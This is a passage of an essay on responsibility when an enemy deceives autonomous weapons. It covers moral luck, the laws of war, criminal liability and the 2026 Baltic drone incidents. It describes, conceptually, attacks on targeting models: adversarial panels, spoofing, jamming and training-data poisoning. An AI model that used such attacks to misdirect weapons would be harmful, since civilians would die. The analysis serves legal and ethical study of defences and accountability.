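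People can also misread genuine video, as they did before a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. Talbert and Wolfendale recount in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that Americans had followed a white Toyota for hours and, according to the Pentagon's investigation, saw what they expected to see.

A human check is therefore useful mainly when the person has information the enemy hasn't falsified, and the time and willingness to use it. A deployer who relies on an officer with neither has done little to make the weapon safer. Klincewicz's sealed weapon would allow no such check.

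### Deceived soldiers and safer alternatives

Enemies, rivals and informants deceived soldiers long before there were drones. In 2008 US special forces and Afghan commandos raided the Afghan village of Azizabad while hundreds of people were gathered to honour a dead tribal leader. According to CBS News, Afghan officials said a rival of the dead man had misled the Americans with false information. The former commander of a CIA-backed Afghan strike force blamed informants for any civilians his men had killed. "It was the source who got it wrong," he told The Independent (*Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*).

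That excuse is hasty, because an officer should ask whether an informant has a grudge and look for evidence from someone else. Whoever sends a drone should meet the same standard of reasonable checks.

Applying it may still lead to different precautions for drones and soldiers. A panel that fools one drone can fool every drone with the same model until A changes something, whereas a lie that fools one officer may not fool the next. A soldier can also ask why somebody has covered a silo in odd patterns. But a drone has no life to lose by holding its fire, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. So drones need more testing for shared weaknesses, and their users have less excuse for letting them fire when the target is in doubt.

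Fielding a manipulable weapon may be the safer choice for civilians. Simpson and Müller compare an autonomous weapon to a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam exposes the villagers to a new danger, since it might burst, but they are better off if their overall risk of drowning falls. Likewise, Simpson and Müller would allow an army to use autonomous weapons if the weapons expose civilians on the other side to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would. They also require the army to make that risk as low as is technologically feasible.

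Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to the importance of sparing soldiers unnecessary risk, as *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) does. This is a good reason to prefer a drone if civilians are no worse off. But Simpson and Müller deny that an army may raise the risk to the other side's civilians to protect its own troops. If they are right, A can't justify sending an easily diverted drone solely on the grounds that its pilots stay at home.

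### What care is worth

Suppose A plans 200 drone sorties against depots near civilians. B diverts 2% of the drones, or 4, and each diversion kills 0.5 civilians on average, so the expected number of deaths is 2. If A hardens the drones, B diverts only 0.5%, or 1 drone, and the expected number of deaths falls to 0.5, which saves 1.5 lives. If hardening costs a modest sum and takes a week, A has no good excuse for leaving it out. If it takes a year, during which A has to use weapons that kill more civilians, A may be right to send the drones as they are.

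Hardening can cause deaths as well as cost money, because hardened models tend to be less accurate when nobody is interfering, as Bunzel found in tests on everyday photographs. Suppose that, without interference, an ordinary drone hits the wrong thing on 1% of sorties and a hardened one on 1.5%, with an average of 0.5 deaths each time. Over 200 sorties, the hardened drone makes one more mistake and causes 0.5 more deaths, so hardening now saves 1 life instead of 1.5.

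B can change the 2%, which the example has so far treated as fixed. Suppose B interferes with one drone in ten and succeeds 20% of the time, which gives the 2%. Against hardened drones, B succeeds only 5% of the time. Once B learns that interference works, it may try it on every drone. Or B may recover a hardened drone, study it, and return to a 20% success rate after 50 sorties. The table gives the expected deaths over all 200 sorties, including those from the drones' own mistakes.

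| What B does | Deaths with ordinary drones | Deaths with hardened drones |
|---|---|---|
| Interferes with one drone in ten | 3 | 2 |
| Interferes with every drone | 21 | 6.5 |
| Interferes with one in ten and defeats the hardening after 50 sorties | 3 | 3.125 |

Hardening saves 14.5 lives if B tries harder, but causes slightly more deaths than it prevents if B soon gets around it. How often B interferes can also change which weapon is safer for civilians. Suppose artillery would kill 6 civilians attacking the same depots. If B interferes with one drone in ten, even ordinary drones kill fewer civilians than that, but A should still harden them if it expects the hardening to last, because Simpson and Müller require the lowest feasible risk. If B interferes with every drone, even hardened drones kill more civilians than artillery would.

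Last month's diversion rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to launch next month. A should have its own engineers attack the drone as B would, with a captured copy and plenty of time, and use the results to estimate what B could achieve. A still won't know how often B will try. It can deal with some of that uncertainty by deciding beforehand what rate of diversions would make it stop launching, and then monitoring the rate.

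### Known, suspected and unknown weaknesses

A weakness is known if someone on A's side has found it. Suppose A's engineers write a report saying they have seen the model classify silos with patterned panels as fuel tanks. A commander who has read the report and still sends the drone to a district full of silos, without extra precautions or a pressing need, is reckless. If the report never left the laboratory, the commander may be blameless, but the army is at fault for not passing it on. Talbert and Wolfendale point out that large military organisations divide information among many people, so that each can truthfully say they didn't know.

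A suspected weakness is one that A has reason to expect but hasn't confirmed. Today this covers the general danger of adversarial inputs in any learned model that A hasn't tested. Talbert and Wolfendale use the philosopher Säde Hormio's term "knowable recognized unknowns" for things an organisation realises it doesn't know and could find out. A's first duty is to investigate. If it needs the drone before it can finish, it should act on its best estimate of the danger. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30% chance that the model has a weakness that would let B divert 10% of the drones. A commander who hears this knows there is a 3% risk that B could divert any given drone. Ignoring that risk could be reckless, even though nobody has proved that the weakness exists.

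A has an excuse if it didn't know about a weakness and no reasonable inquiry would have revealed it or given A grounds to suspect it. A can't use that excuse if it stayed ignorant by cancelling the tests. A may also have a general duty to be cautious, because it knows that B is looking for weaknesses that A hasn't thought of. For example, A could launch the first few drones at isolated targets, which would show how B's interference affects them while putting fewer people at risk.

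### After the first incident

A single diversion can greatly increase A's estimate of the risk. Suppose A thought there was a 90% chance that B could divert only 0.1% of A's drones and a 10% chance that B could divert 5%. If B diverts one of the first ten, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 78%, assuming each sortie is independent. A can no longer call the danger remote, and a commander who knows this and launches the eleventh drone in the same way is likely to be reckless, even if the first commander did nothing wrong.

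A should first find out whether B caused the strike and how, which means keeping the drone's records and recovering its wreckage. Meanwhile, A should warn every unit that uses the same model, and stop or restrict flights wherever the same failure could kill civilians. The repair has to match the method B used, since a new image model won't stop spoofing.

Grounding every drone after one diversion would sometimes be a mistake. Soldiers might then use weapons that kill more civilians, and B would learn that it could stop A's attacks by steering a single drone into a village. Until A understands what caused the diversion, it may be enough to restrict flights near people or limit the drones to targets that a person can confirm independently.

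The political scientist Neta Crawford uses the term "systemic collateral damage" for civilian deaths that predictably recur because of how a military organisation works. According to Talbert and Wolfendale, Crawford found that the number of civilians killed rose and fell when American forces changed their rules of engagement or procedures, so at least some of the deaths were avoidable. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths in the US drone campaigns resulted from honest mistakes that excuse people from blame, because the military left known faults in place and cared too little about the people at risk.

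An army may also fail to correct a fault because it is badly run, so a repeated failure isn't conclusive proof of indifference. But Talbert and Wolfendale suggest a useful test: whether military planners would accept the same level of care from an enemy whose attacks endangered their own civilians. If A would be outraged to learn that B kept using a drone that had hit one of A's villages, without changing anything, A should hold itself to the same standard.

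### Answering for the deaths or only for the risk

Suppose two of A's commanders each launch a drone after carelessly skipping the same check, and B diverts both. One drone kills five people at the grain store and the other lands in an empty field. The commanders made the same choice with the same information, and neither controlled where the drone came down. It seems odd to blame one more than the other, but it also seems odd to say the commander whose drone killed five people did nothing worse than take a risk.

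Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one has a child in the way. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, argues that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian is more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who doesn't.

David Enoch defends the opposite view by comparing moral judgements with judgements about whether a choice was rational. When a basketball coach picks a player to take the last shot, whether she chose wisely depends on what she knew then, not on whether the ball goes in. By the same reasoning, the two commanders are equally to blame.

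Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery offer some support for this view. People who compared a harmless outcome with a harmful one tended to blame both agents equally. Those who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. These results can't settle the moral question, but they suggest that some of the extra blame comes from inferring carelessness from a bad result, an error that anyone investigating the grain store strike could also make.

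The best way to reconcile the two reactions seems to be Zimmerman's distinction between how much a person is responsible for and how blameworthy they are. The commander whose drone hit the grain store is responsible for more, because five people died from the danger that made the launch careless. That commander owes their families an explanation and an apology, while the other commander owes nobody either. But the two were equally careless and are equally blameworthy. Someone at fault for fielding a weapon can therefore be answerable for deaths as well as for risk, without being more blameworthy than an equally careless colleague who was lucky.

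Even a commander who took every reasonable precaution shouldn't dismiss the deaths. Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to make amends. Susan Wolf regards this readiness to take responsibility for what one has caused as a virtue. She likens it to generosity because it goes beyond what justice requires.

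If luck doesn't affect how blameworthy a commander is, an army that investigates only the launches that killed civilians will miss most of the carelessness. At a diversion rate of 2%, 98 in every 100 careless launches would not be diverted, and the army would have to review some of those too.

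## What the laws of war require, and who commits the crime

The laws of war also judge commanders largely by what they knew and decided, not only by who died. The main treaty on these questions, Additional Protocol I of 1977, supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, though the United States has not. Its negotiators had gunners and bomber crews in mind, so lawyers have to work out what it requires of someone who sends a drone that an enemy may deceive.

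### Reviewing the weapon

Under Article 36, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The most relevant ban covers weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A drone that reaches the depot on 99 flights in 100 passes easily. The right conclusion is less clear if B can redirect half of A's drones. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature, and finds that states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable.

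B's interference is part of the conditions in which A expects to fly, like darkness or rain, so A's reviewers need to consider it even if Article 36 concerns a weapon's normal use. They could fairly argue that the negotiators did not expect states to foresee every possible misuse if the question were about misuse by A's own soldiers. The reviewers learn little about how the drone will behave in this war from tests with a clean satellite signal and unaltered silos. They need results from flights with jammed and false signals, tests by engineers who are trying to fool the model, and records of where the training data came from. Article 36 doesn't specify any of this evidence, and it doesn't oblige A to publish its findings.

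Since an adaptive weapon's model changes after approval, A could review every version as a new weapon. If the model is retrained weekly, A may find it more practical to approve a range of behaviour and ground any version that falls outside it.

Bo also cites a suggestion by the legal scholar Paola Gaeta that individuals could be criminally responsible for a seriously deficient review. This would be true only if Article 36 binds the people who study and adopt weapons as well as the state. The article is addressed to states, so a prosecutor would have trouble using it against an individual.

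### Precautions before and during an attack

Article 57 applies to each operation. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible. They must not launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

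The duty to choose weapons carefully is the one most relevant to deception. Suppose A has two drones that could destroy the depot, and one holds its course much better under jamming. The commander should send that one if feasible. The United Kingdom declared on joining the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A might therefore be entitled to save its few jam-resistant drones for a target in a crowded city, but it could not hold them back merely because they cost more than the commander would like to spend.

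The duty to call off an attack assumes that somebody can. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet shells are lawful, so the Protocol doesn't forbid every weapon that can't be recalled. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a long-range drone may fly for hours. The comparison with shells gets weaker as the flight gets longer, because civilians have more time to move and the enemy has more time to interfere.

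The risk of diversion alone would rarely make an attack on an oil depot break the rule against excessive harm. If B diverts 2% of drones and each diversion kills 0.5 civilians on average, as in the earlier example, diversion causes an expected 0.01 deaths per launch. But if A could feasibly have cut the 2% to 0.5% and did not, it has probably broken the rule on precautions, however small the expected toll. A's lawyers should therefore spend more time on what A could have done to protect the drone than on weighing expected deaths against the depot's military value.

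### What states have agreed about deception

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including cyber-security against hacking and data spoofing. Another, which Bo and colleagues quote, is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" at any stage of a weapon's life.

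The principle on hacking shows that states have known about the danger since at least 2019, but it is a weak standard of conduct. It isn't binding, states can follow it merely by considering safeguards, and it applies to developing and acquiring weapons rather than to launching them. It also fits some of the five variants better than others. A false satellite position is clearly spoofed data, but B's panels are real objects that the camera records accurately, so a state could argue that they are neither hacking nor data spoofing.

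The United States has more demanding rules of its own. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The defence analyst Scharre (2023) points out that the previous version required the military to "ensure" this, which was stricter. The new wording is arguably more honest, since nobody can ensure success against an opponent who adapts, but it leaves the department to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

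Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's definition of a "failure" covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain, along with coding errors and malfunctions. The department's engineers therefore have to treat a successful deception as a failure of the weapon. The department would find it awkward to argue afterwards that the deception had nothing to do with the weapon's quality, although the definition is not an admission of legal responsibility.

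On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary asking what would protect people if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that enemies might trigger such incidents on purpose. If an American weapon killed an ally's civilians, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there, which gives an enemy a reason to want the civilians dead besides saving its depot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon has to report any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days, and must also report any waiver granted under it.

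A binding international rule is still years away. The Convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide later whether to make it binding. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law already governs these weapons.

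The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, is more critical. By his account, Russia objected on the last night to the words "negotiate", which became "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were removed. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Until they succeed, A and B have to follow the general rules of 1977. If Russia is right that those rules are sufficient, they must also cover deceived weapons.

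### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the laws of war. It gives camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples. B may therefore lawfully put up plywood fuel tanks in an empty field, paint its trucks so that A's model overlooks them, or spoof a drone into a lake.

Perfidy is deception that invites an enemy to believe that the laws of war require them to spare you, or entitle them to protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. The standard example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire.

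B's patterned panels make a protected building look like a lawful target. This is not perfidy, which typically involves making a lawful target look protected. The panels may still be unlawful, because a lawful ruse must not break any other rule, and the Protocol has rules against attacking civilians and exposing them to danger.

Perfidy could arise if B used a pattern the other way round. Suppose B paints an armoured car so that A's model classifies it as an ambulance, though no person would mistake it for one. A's drones leave it alone, and its crew drives up to A's soldiers and shoots them. Deceiving the model should probably count as deceiving the army that relies on it, although on a literal reading B may have invited nobody's trust, since a model doesn't trust anyone. Armies spare ambulances because they expect them to be harmless, and the rule exists to protect that expectation. If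 B's trick became common, A's engineers would make the model less likely to spare real ambulances.

### When interference is an attack

Most of the rules that protect civilians apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Sending a radio signal can be an attack even though it isn't violent in itself, just as opening a dam to drown a town is an attack even if it only takes turning a wheel. Lawyers who study cyber operations commonly ask whether the people responsible could reasonably expect to cause death, injury or damage, which is also a sensible test for interference with a weapon.

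A takeover meets the test most clearly. Once B's officer controls the drone, it is B's weapon, even though A paid for the explosive. Spoofing also meets the test if B chooses the grain store as the point of impact and expects the drone to strike there. If B pushes the drone off course without knowing where it will come down, the case is more like jamming.

B jamming a drone is like an air defence crew shooting down a missile over a town. Fragments may kill people below, but the crew is attacking the missile, not the town. B still has duties to the people underneath. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control, as far as feasible, from the dangers of those operations. If B could jam the drone over farmland but waits until it is over a suburb, B may break these rules without having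 attacked anyone.

The panels are harder to classify because B puts them up before any drone arrives. A landmine is the closest comparison. Lawyers generally regard laying a mine as an attack once the mine puts someone in direct danger, even if it never goes off. But a mine has its own explosive, while the panels are harmless until A sends a drone. If A sends drones over the district every night, this difference matters little, and B has effectively attacked the store, using A's explosives instead of its own.

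Poisoning the training data is the least like an attack. B can't tell which silo a drone will strike, so calling the tampering an attack on this particular grain store seems strained. If the tampering endangers silos across the country, it is more like scattering mines without recording where they are, which is wrong because nobody can direct the mines at a military target.

The definition also requires violence "against the adversary", and the workers at the grain store are B's own people, so on a literal reading B can't attack them in the Protocol's sense. One could answer that B diverts the drone as part of its fight with A, and that the Protocol does not define civilians by nationality. Even if the literal reading is correct, B still breaks its duty to protect its own civilians, and its officers may be guilty of murder under B's domestic law. This problem doesn't arise if the people in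 the store are A's citizens, for example in a town that B has occupied.

### Human shields

Suppose B parks fuel trucks beside a school, hoping that A will not bomb them. Article 51(7) forbids using the presence of civilians to shield military targets or to favour or impede military operations. Under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57.

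This rule comes closer than any other in the treaty to dealing with an enemy's intervening wrong, and it counts against the deployer's argument because B's wrong doesn't cancel A's duty. By analogy, if B unlawfully steers A's drone into the grain store, A must still answer for any feasible precaution it failed to take. The result is much the same as in the case of the decorator who left the door unlocked.

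The parallel is limited because A's commander doesn't know that B will divert the drone, and so can't weigh the lives of workers in a building nobody on A's side has thought about, whereas a commander who sees the trucks beside the school knows that civilians are there when deciding whether to fire. Article 51(8) keeps A's existing duties in force but adds no new ones, so it gives no reason to condemn A if A took every feasible precaution.

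It is also uncertain whether B's panels would count as shielding. B uses the people near the trucks because they are civilians, but the panels would draw a drone to an empty store just as well, so B gains nothing from the workers' presence. It would be different if B wanted deaths to shame A into grounding its drones, as in Gallego's warning. B would then be using civilians to impede A's operations, though in a way the negotiators probably never imagined.

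States have disagreed more about how much weight an attacker must give to shielded civilians than about whether its duties still apply. Under Britain's 2004 military manual, the attacker must still take precautions but may consider the enemy's unlawful conduct when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. The Pentagon's 2015 manual went further and said that harm to human shields did not prohibit an attack under the rule against excessive harm, a position the Pentagon abandoned in 2016. When France joined the Protocol, it declared that it would apply Article 51(8) only to the extent that doing so did not prevent it from using means it considered indispensable for protecting its own civilians against grave and deliberate violations.

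The British view has some merit, because an army that gives full weight to human shields rewards the enemy for using them. But the children in the school have done nothing to lose their protection. The disagreement matters less for diverted drones, because it affects how A weighs expected harm, which is usually tiny for a single launch, but not A's duty to take precautions.

### The careless commander and the knowing enemy

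A breach of the laws of war isn't always a crime. A state can break Article 57 without any of its officers committing a war crime (the responsibility of states is a separate matter). Bo and colleagues point out that no international rule makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions in attack.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

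A's commander meant to hit an oil depot. Suppose the commander knew that B diverts one drone in five. A consequence that follows one launch in five does not occur in the ordinary course of events. But if the commander launches 50 drones, the chance that B diverts at least one is above 99.99%. A prosecutor could argue that the 50 launches were a single attack and that the commander knew civilians would die.

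Even that probably wouldn't be enough. The first crime doesn't fit, because the commander still directed every drone at the depot. For the second, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew the total harm would be clearly excessive. With 10 diversions and an average of 0.5 deaths in each, the expected toll is 5 deaths, and many courts would hesitate to call that clearly excessive for destroying an army's main fuel supply. A commander who never asked how often B diverts drones is even further from meeting the Statute's standard, although the moral fault may be just as serious.

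More commanders would be criminally liable if recklessness were enough for guilt. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) notes that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for indiscriminate attacks under the Protocol, but that lawyers still dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute.

Command responsibility doesn't fill the gap either. Article 28 of the Statute makes commanders answer for crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing. A drone can't commit a crime, so unless a human subordinate committed one, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

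B's officer is much easier to convict after a takeover, because an officer who sees workers outside the store and flies the drone into it intends to strike them. The Statute punishes directing the attack whether or not anyone dies, so the officer could be guilty even if the drone crashed short of the building. The same is true of someone who spoofs the drone onto a store they know is full of people, perhaps on the theory that they committed the crime through A's deceived commander, who acted as an innocent agent.

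Jamming operators would normally lack the necessary intent, as would planners who put up the panels believing the store was empty. Even if B's people had that intent, the prosecutor would have to answer the argument that B's own citizens are not "the adversary". If B's officials repeatedly diverted drones onto part of their own population as a matter of policy, a charge of crimes against humanity might avoid this problem, because that crime does not depend on which side the victims belong to.

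### Are mistakes in war nobody's crime?

A court could therefore convict the enemy who knowingly redirects a weapon while the careless deployer goes free. Heller would not be surprised that the deployer goes free. In the article Bo replies to, Heller imagines a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions during a long war and kills civilians. He says the soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible, as long as the soldier did not suspect that it might malfunction. He says the same of a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is a tank.

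Heller's example doesn't show that deceived deployers are innocent in general. Unlike a soldier who fires a reliable missile with a rare fault, a commander whose enemy spoofs drones every week has good reason to suspect that the next one may go astray. But a commander who merely suspected this might still not have the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires.

Bo's main objection is that comparing human and machine error is misconceived. Armies combine people and machines, and the mistakes of each can lead to mistakes by the other. Engineers choose the examples a model learns from, and the model's suggestions influence what officers decide. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If B's panels fool a model and an officer approves the strike in 20 seconds,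 it makes little sense to ask whether the mistake was the model's or the officer's. The comparison also lacks a baseline, because nobody has good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong.

Bo expects criminal law to shift in response, focusing more on failures to supervise than on direct acts, and more on risks people should have understood than on what they intended. Causation would depend on what developers and users could foresee. But Bo warns against blaming whoever was nearest. In aviation, pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

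Heller could reply that if human and machine errors are as entangled as Bo believes, nobody can show whether autonomous weapons widen or narrow the accountability gap. And if courts accept recklessness as enough to convict commanders who send drones, they will have trouble explaining why it is not enough to convict an officer who bombs a house on the word of an unreliable informant. Bo might welcome applying the standard to both, since Bo does not think the existing gap is inevitable. But a reform prompted by autonomous weapons would then cover reckless killing in war generally.

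### Programmers

Bo's 2024 chapter considers whether a programmer could be guilty when a weapon strikes civilians. The but-for test includes too many people, so Bo prefers theories that tie causation to risk. One of them holds people responsible only for dangers that they create through their own activity and can avoid. Bo combines this with foreseeability, so that programmers answer for risks they could understand and foresee, if guarding against those risks was part of their job.

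When an enemy interferes with the weapon, this means looking at how they did it, whether the programmer could have foreseen it, and whether anyone could have protected the weapon against that type of attack. For the panels, the answer plausibly depends on whether a better model or a second sensor would have prevented the strike. Bo is more lenient toward the programmer when jamming makes communications fail, or when enemies keep changing their tactics until the model's training no longer fits the battlefield. Such incidents may not be attributable to the programmer at all.

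That leniency seems too broad. A programmer can't stop B from jamming a signal, but can decide what the drone does when it loses the signal. If the programmer has it keep hunting for fuel tanks by camera, wherever it has drifted, the danger comes from the code as well as the jammer.

Holding each person responsible only for the risks of their own job can also leave some risks with nobody. Bo suggests that wrongly labelled data may be the fault of someone other than the programmer, which is fair to the programmer. But if B poisons the data, the programmer can blame the people who labelled the pictures, they can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame B. Unless A makes it somebody's job to check for tampering, nobody's job includes the risk that killed the workers.

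A conviction faces two further obstacles. The first is that a war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict, and a programmer may finish work years before the war. Bo answers that programmers sometimes update a weapon during a war, and that their control arguably continues through the weapon's behaviour. The second obstacle is the mental element. Bo accepts that a merely negligent programmer commits no war crime, so a conviction depends on whether courts will accept recklessness.

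### An offence of negligent deployment

Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new crime called Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems. It would cover people and companies responsible for designing, deploying or controlling fully autonomous weapons if their negligence causes unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. Vuletić wants countries to adopt similar versions of the crime in their national laws.

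A court would find the accused negligent only if they failed two standards. The first is what a careful and reasonable person would have foreseen and done. The second is what the accused could have foreseen, given their intelligence, education and experience. An officer whom the army never taught about adversarial inputs might fail only the first. The engineer who wrote a report on silos with patterned panels and then approved the model unchanged would fail both.

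Vuletić's critics should acknowledge that the offence has the advantage of covering substantial risks as well as actual harm. A court could convict a commander who carelessly launched a drone, even if it came down in an empty field.

But the proposal is unclear about how much fault it requires. Vuletić offers judges a test of whether the harm was foreseeable, beginning with what the accused knew about the system's capabilities and limits. The test is meant to show whether the accused acted with "knowledge or recklessness", and not just negligently. If the prosecution has to prove knowledge or recklessness, the tester who forgot to check the training labels would be acquitted, even though the offence was designed for people like that.

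Vuletić is too severe in another passage. If a weapon causes harm because it can't correctly assess a new situation, he would look for criminal liability in the programmer who failed to build a system that could. No programmer can build a model that assesses every situation correctly, least of all when an enemy is designing situations to defeat it. Under a fair version of the offence, a court would ask whether the programmer took the precautions that a competent engineer would have taken against a capable enemy, and would acquit one who did, even if B's attack succeeded.

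Vuletić expects resistance from states that prefer to punish only intentional crimes, particularly in military matters. Their reasons are partly selfish, but they also have a respectable one, which is that officers who fear prison for an honest misjudgement may choose older weapons that kill more civilians but carry less legal risk. Extending the offence to careless use of any weapon would remove that incentive, but it would also make the offence much harder for states to accept.

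## The drones diverted into neighbouring countries in 2026

Since March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russia have repeatedly strayed into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and several have crashed there. Ukraine says Russian electronic warfare (jamming and spoofing) diverted them. If so, Ukraine is roughly in the position of State A in the oil depot case, and Russia in that of State B. But these drones came down in countries that were not at war with either side, so the rules on what states owe each other matter here as much as the rules on how to fight.

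### From March to December

The first drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania on 23 March. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, concludes that it had probably veered off course during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one drone crashed in the Latvian village of Dobročina and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. Their target may have been the Russian port of Ust-Luga. A Ukrainian drone had entered Estonia in August 2025, but such incursions had been rare.

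On 7 May, drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and struck an oil depot about 40 km from the border. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, counts two drones. Just Security counts three, of which one exploded at the depot, one crashed in a field and one flew back out of Latvia. Höller may have left out the one that flew away. The strike damaged four empty storage tanks and hurt nobody. By then stray Ukrainian drones had caused no reported deaths or injuries anywhere, which Höller thinks was mostly luck.

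The political damage was greater. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May after the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, called on him to go. Her coalition then collapsed and she resigned too. Both lost office because Latvia had failed to stop the drones. Officials had first said they did not shoot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and infrastructure below, but Sprūds then said that Latvia had to shoot drones down.

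On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. NATO said its Baltic air mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance (Sytas, Ahlander and Balmforth, 2026, *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO’s eastern flank*).

The next serious incident happened at sea on 5 June, when a Ukrainian naval drone (an uncrewed boat) blew itself up near an oil terminal in Constanța, Romania's largest port. According to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026), Ukraine's navy said that it had lost control of the boat because of Russian electronic warfare and had warned Romania. The authorities evacuated the port, and the explosion caused no casualties. Russia's embassy denied any involvement. Romania's defence ministry later said that Ukraine had confirmed losing control of four naval drones the day before the explosion (Popescu,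 *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, 2026).

The incidents continued into the autumn. On the night before 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report that one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down one of the drones over Lithuania and failed (Euronews (2026), in *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia. Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the first drone's origin (Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

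In early December Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory, including the one that the NATO jet shot down. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) also reports his remark that attackers had sent thousands of drones at Russian targets near Estonia over the same period.

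If "thousands" means at least 2,000, then no more than about 2% of the drones entered Estonia and 0.3% came down there. These figures leave out drones that strayed into other countries or hit the wrong place inside Russia, where a diverted drone is probably most likely to kill someone. They may also include some that strayed without Russian interference, so they don't measure how often Russia diverts drones.

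### Who blamed whom

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 10 May that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that hit Latvia. A spokesman for his ministry, Heorhii Tykhyi, later told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to prove this. Sytas and colleagues report no details of that intelligence. They also quote a Ukrainian military source as saying that a "serious" investigation was still trying to establish how Russia was doing it. Both statements could be true, since Ukraine could learn of a Russian order without knowing the technique, but outsiders have little to check.

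The Baltic governments mostly blamed Russia. Latvia summoned Russia's senior diplomat in Riga and formally protested. OSW notes that the three governments chose to stress Russia's responsibility as the aggressor, not that of Ukraine, which was defending itself. Still, Estonian officials told Kyiv that the incursions were unhelpful and that they expected Ukraine to control its drones better.

Russia accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, but they and Ukraine deny it. Russia's ambassador to the UN also claimed that Ukraine planned to launch drones from inside Latvia, and warned that Russia would fire back. Latvia's envoy called the claim "pure fiction".

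A senior military source in Sweden, a country friendly to Ukraine, told Reuters that Ukraine was deliberately flying its drones close to the Baltic border and using the border as a kind of shield, because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said Ukraine chose routes to minimise the danger to its allies.

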